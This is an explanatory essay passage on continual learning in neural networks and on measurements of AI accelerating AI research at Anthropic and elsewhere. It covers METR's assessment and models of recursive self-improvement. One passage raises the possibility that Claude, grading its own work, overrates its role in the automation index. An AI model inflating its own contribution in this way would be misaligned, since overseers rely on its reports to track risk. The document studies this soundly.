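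The two studies also disagree about what to control. *RL's Razor* measures how much the model's answers change on the new task, because nobody can list everything a large model could already do. Luo and colleagues reply that the change in its answers on the old tasks is what matters, and that penalizing changes on the new task didn't reliably help. Their method protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. When they protected the same number of weights at random, final accuracy was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

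Averages can also hide forgetting. If a model forgets 20 answers and learns 20 others, its score stays the same, but someone who relied on the first 20 is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared answers one by one in almost 30 combinations of model and training. After correcting for lucky guesses, it found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with some of the larger losses in knowledge of culture. Some of the measured forgetting may come from answering in the wrong format rather than from lost knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president with code. Showing the model a few examples of the right format partly solved this problem.

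### Learning new tasks and keeping old ones

The small network would have reached u = 8 and v = −6 if its hospital training had also included the flood question. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. It is simple, but the old data may be private or too large to keep.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that a language model can keep earlier skills by practising on examples it generates itself. They taught a small model four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Ordinary training destroyed the earlier skills, but the model forgot none of them when it generated examples of the old tasks and practised them alongside the new one. The same approach almost entirely prevented forgetting when a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing chips.

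Replay can't help once a network is full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a billion weights might hold 250 to 500 megabytes. When they trained a very small model on a huge amount of English and Spanish text, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on much less text could improve its Spanish without that loss. The two-weight network has a similar limit. If a third task had inputs 1 and 0 and the answer 5, u would have to be 5, but the first two tasks require it to be 8. To keep accumulating skills, an owner must eventually use a bigger network.

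Preventing forgetting isn't enough either. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on five sequences of reasoning tasks. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.5 percentage points on average. Yet the models ended at 88% of the performance they reached when trained on all the tasks together, partly because they learned less from each task. A penalty for departing from old answers improved retention by 5.4 points but reduced the gain from training on each new task by 5.0.

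Replay worked much better, provided that the model solved the old problems again. On a sequence of ten text puzzles, final accuracy was 63.3% when the current model wrote new solutions to the old problems, close to the 65.3% from training on all ten puzzles together. It was 49.9% without replay and 47.5% when the model practised on solutions from an earlier version of itself. Practice on one puzzle also tended to help with others. The model got better at a water-jug puzzle both before training on it and after moving on to other puzzles.

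Most deployed models still have fixed weights, so they don't learn permanently from their work. One obstacle to changing this is the lack of rewards, because much of what people want a model to learn comes as examples rather than as problems a program can mark. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid the need for rewards by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy sees a worked example that the student copy doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's.

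With this method, one model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, without getting worse at the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. But the method took about four times as long to run, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from the examples in its prompt. The experiment also covered only three skills, while Dohare and colleagues tested thousands of tasks.

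### Notes and libraries of skills

A system can also keep what it learns outside its weights, in notes, documents or programs. When a request comes in, software searches this store and adds the most relevant items to the model's prompt. Adding a note changes neither the weights nor the other notes, so it avoids catastrophic forgetting. But a note helps only if the search finds it and the model interprets it correctly.

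Part of the self-distillation study compares the two kinds of memory. Shenfeld and colleagues collected articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. They asked direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| How the model got the information | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
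|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The outside store did best, but only slightly, and it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers always supplied the right article, which a real search would sometimes miss. This was a test of facts, and skills may be harder to write down.

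Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs for jobs such as making a tool. It saves the programs that work in a library of skills, and later programs can call them. Without the library, Voyager's progress levelled off. The library also helped when the agent started again in a new Minecraft world with new tasks and no possessions. However, the new world had the same rules, so the agent was reusing its skills in a similar setting, and the programs would not work outside Minecraft.

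Keeping earlier reasoning greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but that improvement was within single games, so it doesn't show whether notes from one game would help with the next. The first results from Epoch AI's board-game test suggested that models struggle to improve even at the same game. Notes can also go out of date. A note that one ward is always short of nurses on Mondays becomes misleading if the ward closes, although a note is much easier to correct than a model weight.

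### Free copies that lose value quickly

Forgetting matters less to the owner of an AI system than it would to a person, because the owner can copy the weights for almost nothing. The town can keep the flood model and let the hospital retrain a copy.

Keeping separate copies of a model adds to the owner's stock of skills, but no single system has all of them. If a flood were about to send hundreds of people to the hospital, one copy would have to pass its flood forecasts to the other. Combining the copies is difficult. Some researchers merge models by averaging their weights, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

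Trained models also lose value quickly. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the lead on its capability index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks, though some of these changes may have been by small margins. A model that loses the lead can still do everything it did before, but it loses value because a better one is available, as an old machine tool does. This is a serious problem for a company that sells access to the best model, but it matters much less to a hospital whose staffing model still works.

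### What one model passes to the next

Such rapid progress would be hard to explain if developers built each leading model from nothing. They can carry over several things from one model to the next, and the evidence for each is different.

A network keeps what it learns most directly in its weights. In Dohare and colleagues' second image test, inherited weights helped until the network had learned about 40 kinds of image. *FIRE* (2026) examined language models that went through a second stage of pretraining. These models had lost some of their ability to learn, but resetting all their weights still worked badly, so what the old weights contained was more useful than a fresh start.

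Even so, Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most common way to add a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together. The developer then accumulates data but not trained skill, and repeating the same learning each time can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

A developer can also train a new model on an old one's answers, which is called distillation. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the answers of one trained by reinforcement learning, the fresh model learned the task and forgot as little as its teacher had. Harmon and colleagues' comparison included smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Training with such reasoning traces generally brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Distillation therefore transfers some skill between networks, even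 ones of different designs, which can't simply use each other's weights. But it requires new training and transfers only what appears in the answers.

Methods are the easiest to pass on, but they don't always work in a new setting. *FIRE* introduced a way to restore a network's ability to learn by partly resetting its weights. When *Beyond Forgetting* tried it on sequences of reasoning tasks, the models forgot so much that they ended at 29% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks together. Researchers had to run the experiment to find this out. In all these studies, people decided what to carry over and checked whether it had worked.

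## AI used to improve AI: what has been measured

AI companies now use AI systems for most of their programming and for some of that deciding and checking. This is the most literal form of reinvestment, and it is so recent that the evidence changes from month to month.

No one has run the ideal test, which would take AI away from half of a laboratory and compare how fast each half improved its models over a year. Researchers have instead measured separate steps in a sequence: AI does some of the work, individual researchers get faster, the laboratory improves its models faster, and the better models do still more of the work. Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. It suggests tracking other figures, such as the share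 of research spending that goes on capital. Most such figures are private. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most measurements of AI being used to improve AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

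Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and reached AL5 in none of it.

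To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the 26% is too high, though the same bias would probably have raised February's figure too.

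The index doesn't measure how much faster the laboratory works. If the tasks in the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, the laboratory would work about 1.35 times as fast. If people spent as long supervising Claude as they used to spend on those tasks, the laboratory would work no faster.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and no outsider has checked them.

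### More code, and how much more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who stresses that his colleagues disagree with his conclusions, has examined what the eightfold figure implies. He notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even code output only up to a limit. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instantaneous, she could finish twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code, but not eight times as much.

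Some part of that simple picture must therefore be wrong for Anthropic. Researchers may now be using code in place of other work, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Or each project may now contain far more code, much of it of little value. The first would mean a large gain in research, and the second could mean almost none.

Software development more widely gives some reason to suspect the second. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A laboratory's software can be useful without being downloaded, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they show that coding activity can be a poor predictor of output.

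A 2025 randomised trial by METR avoided the problem of counting code by measuring how long tasks took. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Even afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

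In METR's follow-up, by contrast, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and they held back tasks they thought it would help with most. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit. It also suggests that the cleanest study design is becoming hard to use just as the effect gets large enough to matter.

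The first trial's result is out of date as a measure of AI because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker, but its finding about self-assessment may still apply. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated a multiple of about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because well-calibrated answers are known to be hard to get.

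### Whether AI can do the research itself

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The exercise tests a small version of the loop in which AI improves AI, because faster training code helps to produce the next model. But the speed-up factor depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains commercial models, so it should contain much less waste.

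Another Anthropic experiment, closer to open-ended research, tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of this gap. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared the results, closed 97%.

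The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. At about $22.50 an hour they were cheap, but they had ten times as many working hours as the two people, if each person worked a 40-hour week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The purpose of the research was to find results that transfer to models of the size that Anthropic sells, but this one "didn't transfer cleanly".

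In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a rubric. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the contrast with Anthropic's experiment makes sense, because an agent without a score can't just try hundreds of things and keep what scores well. It has to know what would count as a good answer.

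Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement too. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

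Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, which made a high score easier to get. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's day contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. That is below human judgement, but closer to it than one might expect from the rejected papers. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, because all the models faced the same moments and the same judging procedure.

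### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed roughly 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

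METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use.

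The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

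The estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic differ enormously.

| Measure | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates, October 2026 | Own output with AI and without it | About 12 |
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 and 2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates, March 2026 | Own output with AI and without it | 4 |
| Benchmark index | Growth after October 2025 and before | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | Pace of improvement now and in March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |

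These don't necessarily conflict. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the company's work and didn't help with the rest, the company would work about twice as fast overall. Staff also compared themselves with having no AI at all, whereas the benchmark comparison starts from a period when they already had some. But METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal polls.

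Faster improvement could also have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't start adding training computation at a faster rate. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7.

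Under its safety rules, Anthropic pays special attention to whether AI has doubled its pace of research. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling due to AI. An overall pace of 2 with an AI contribution of 1.7 would be consistent with that finding, because only the part due to AI counts, although METR's range also includes a true doubling. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

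In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public document understated the acceleration.

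METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. The larger difficulty is that Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR has therefore examined Anthropic's figures, but nobody else can examine METR's reasoning, and no comparable assessment of OpenAI's research pace exists.

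### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace shows that reinvestment works, but later gains could still shrink towards zero. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

METR's result two months later doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's stock of computing was growing throughout. METR ruled out only faster growth in training computation. Steady growth in computing could have supplied, say, half of the old pace on a scale like the Epoch index, where the contributions of computing and algorithms add together. If that half stayed the same while the total doubled, progress from everything else must have tripled. The effect on software could therefore be larger than the headline figure. But nobody has observed progress with a fixed supply of chips, which is the case the software-only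 models describe.

In those models, growth keeps accelerating only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) estimated *r* from past research by comparing gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort, and found the limited evidence leaned towards a value above 1. Davidson's later modelling used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both growth that fades and growth that keeps accelerating.

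These estimates depend largely on how effort is counted and how experiments are treated. The number of people in a field can grow much faster than the amount of good research they do. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year, and if some of the gains attributed to their effort came from that computing power, the true *r* for thinking alone is lower. But a measure of training efficiency leaves out improvements that make a model more capable in other ways, and including them would raise *r*.

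*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power used for experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, laboratories respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per researcher. If it is near zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, and adding millions of AI researchers without more chips would soon stop speeding up research.

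The first calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning that laboratories would use about six times as much computing per researcher if its relative price halved. At that elasticity, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop. The second calculation gave an elasticity of roughly zero, at which a shortage would stop it.

The first calculation counts all computation alike, while the second counts experiments at the scale of the largest current models. Those models have grown so much that each experiment costs more even though computation has become cheaper. Which calculation is more relevant depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms save more at larger scales, which suggests that small experiments can mislead. But developers may have found such algorithms only because they expected more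 chips every year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposed. The data cover only four companies, too few to show which calculation is right.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously obstruct progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the details. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That infers a lot from the absence of visible obstacles. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though METR saw early signs that this might change.

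Anthropic has already met one bottleneck other than computing power. When Claude began to write most of the company's code, people couldn't review it fast enough. The company now has Claude review every change first, which is also a form of reinvestment. By Anthropic's own analysis, this review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

### Whether the gains reach other fields

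All these measurements concern AI research or tasks that a program can grade. For instrumental intelligence to be comparable to general capital, a system that got better at AI research would also have to become better, or quickly make its successor better, at medicine, politics and planning nursing shifts. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, but offers no measurement of this.

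Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the gains mostly won't spread without a great deal of work outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests while learning little about the world.

His argument starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practise, which he says explains why a model can do well in a bar examination and still lose at noughts and crosses. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises, where each engineer spends about a week correcting one observed failure in a leading model. Like Epoch AI, he takes developers' demand for such specialised training as a sign that practising one skill does little to improve others.

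Reed thinks programming is an exception because the internet holds a vast record of the work itself. For most other jobs, such as negotiating with an armed group or running a company, it holds only descriptions and advice. A model that learns from these is like an AlphaZero trained on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help, because the records of the work don't exist.

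Reed gives two reasons to doubt that simulation, the obvious workaround, would solve this problem. First, the automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated exercise was improving the real skill. He notes that even in programming, maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic marker accepts on a well-known benchmark. Second, he argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information, such as what customers will pay for, comes into existence only when people make choices, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed admits that part of his case is a guess.

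The evidence on transfer only partly supports Reed. Anthropic's focus on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which fits his view. But when Ren and colleagues trained a capable model on an arithmetic game, its science score rose 9 points, so training on one task can improve performance on another. That model had already been trained on a good deal of science, though, and Reed could reply that nobody has yet written down the equivalent knowledge for most jobs.

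A stronger reply is that automated researchers don't need to teach a system every job. They could improve how fast it learns, so that it can learn each job after it starts, as a new employee does. Reed anticipates this and asks how they would recognise a better learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but they already have quite a wide range. They could hold back whole kinds of task, such as unfamiliar games, old weather records or scientific data that the system has never seen, and measure how much experience it needs to master each one. ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, works roughly this way.

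That reply is a good one about learning speed, although a system that learns games quickly might still be slow to learn how a hospital works. The system would still need a real hospital to learn from, because a planner has to see how nurses respond to one rota before it can improve the next. Better learning could reduce the number of rotas it has to try but couldn't make a four-week rota finish sooner, and the same is true of the slow experiments in the growth models. Anthropic concedes much the same about medicine, where no intelligence can find out early what a drug does over decades.

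Copies could shorten the wait further if 20 hospitals each tried a different rota and one system learned from them all. Reed's isolated data centre is also unlike any existing company, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have customers who use their models for all kinds of work. He thinks superintelligence may be possible, but that it has to come through this kind of use. In his view, the hospital's records of what happened after each rota would be valuable to an AI company, and the hospital could refuse to share them.
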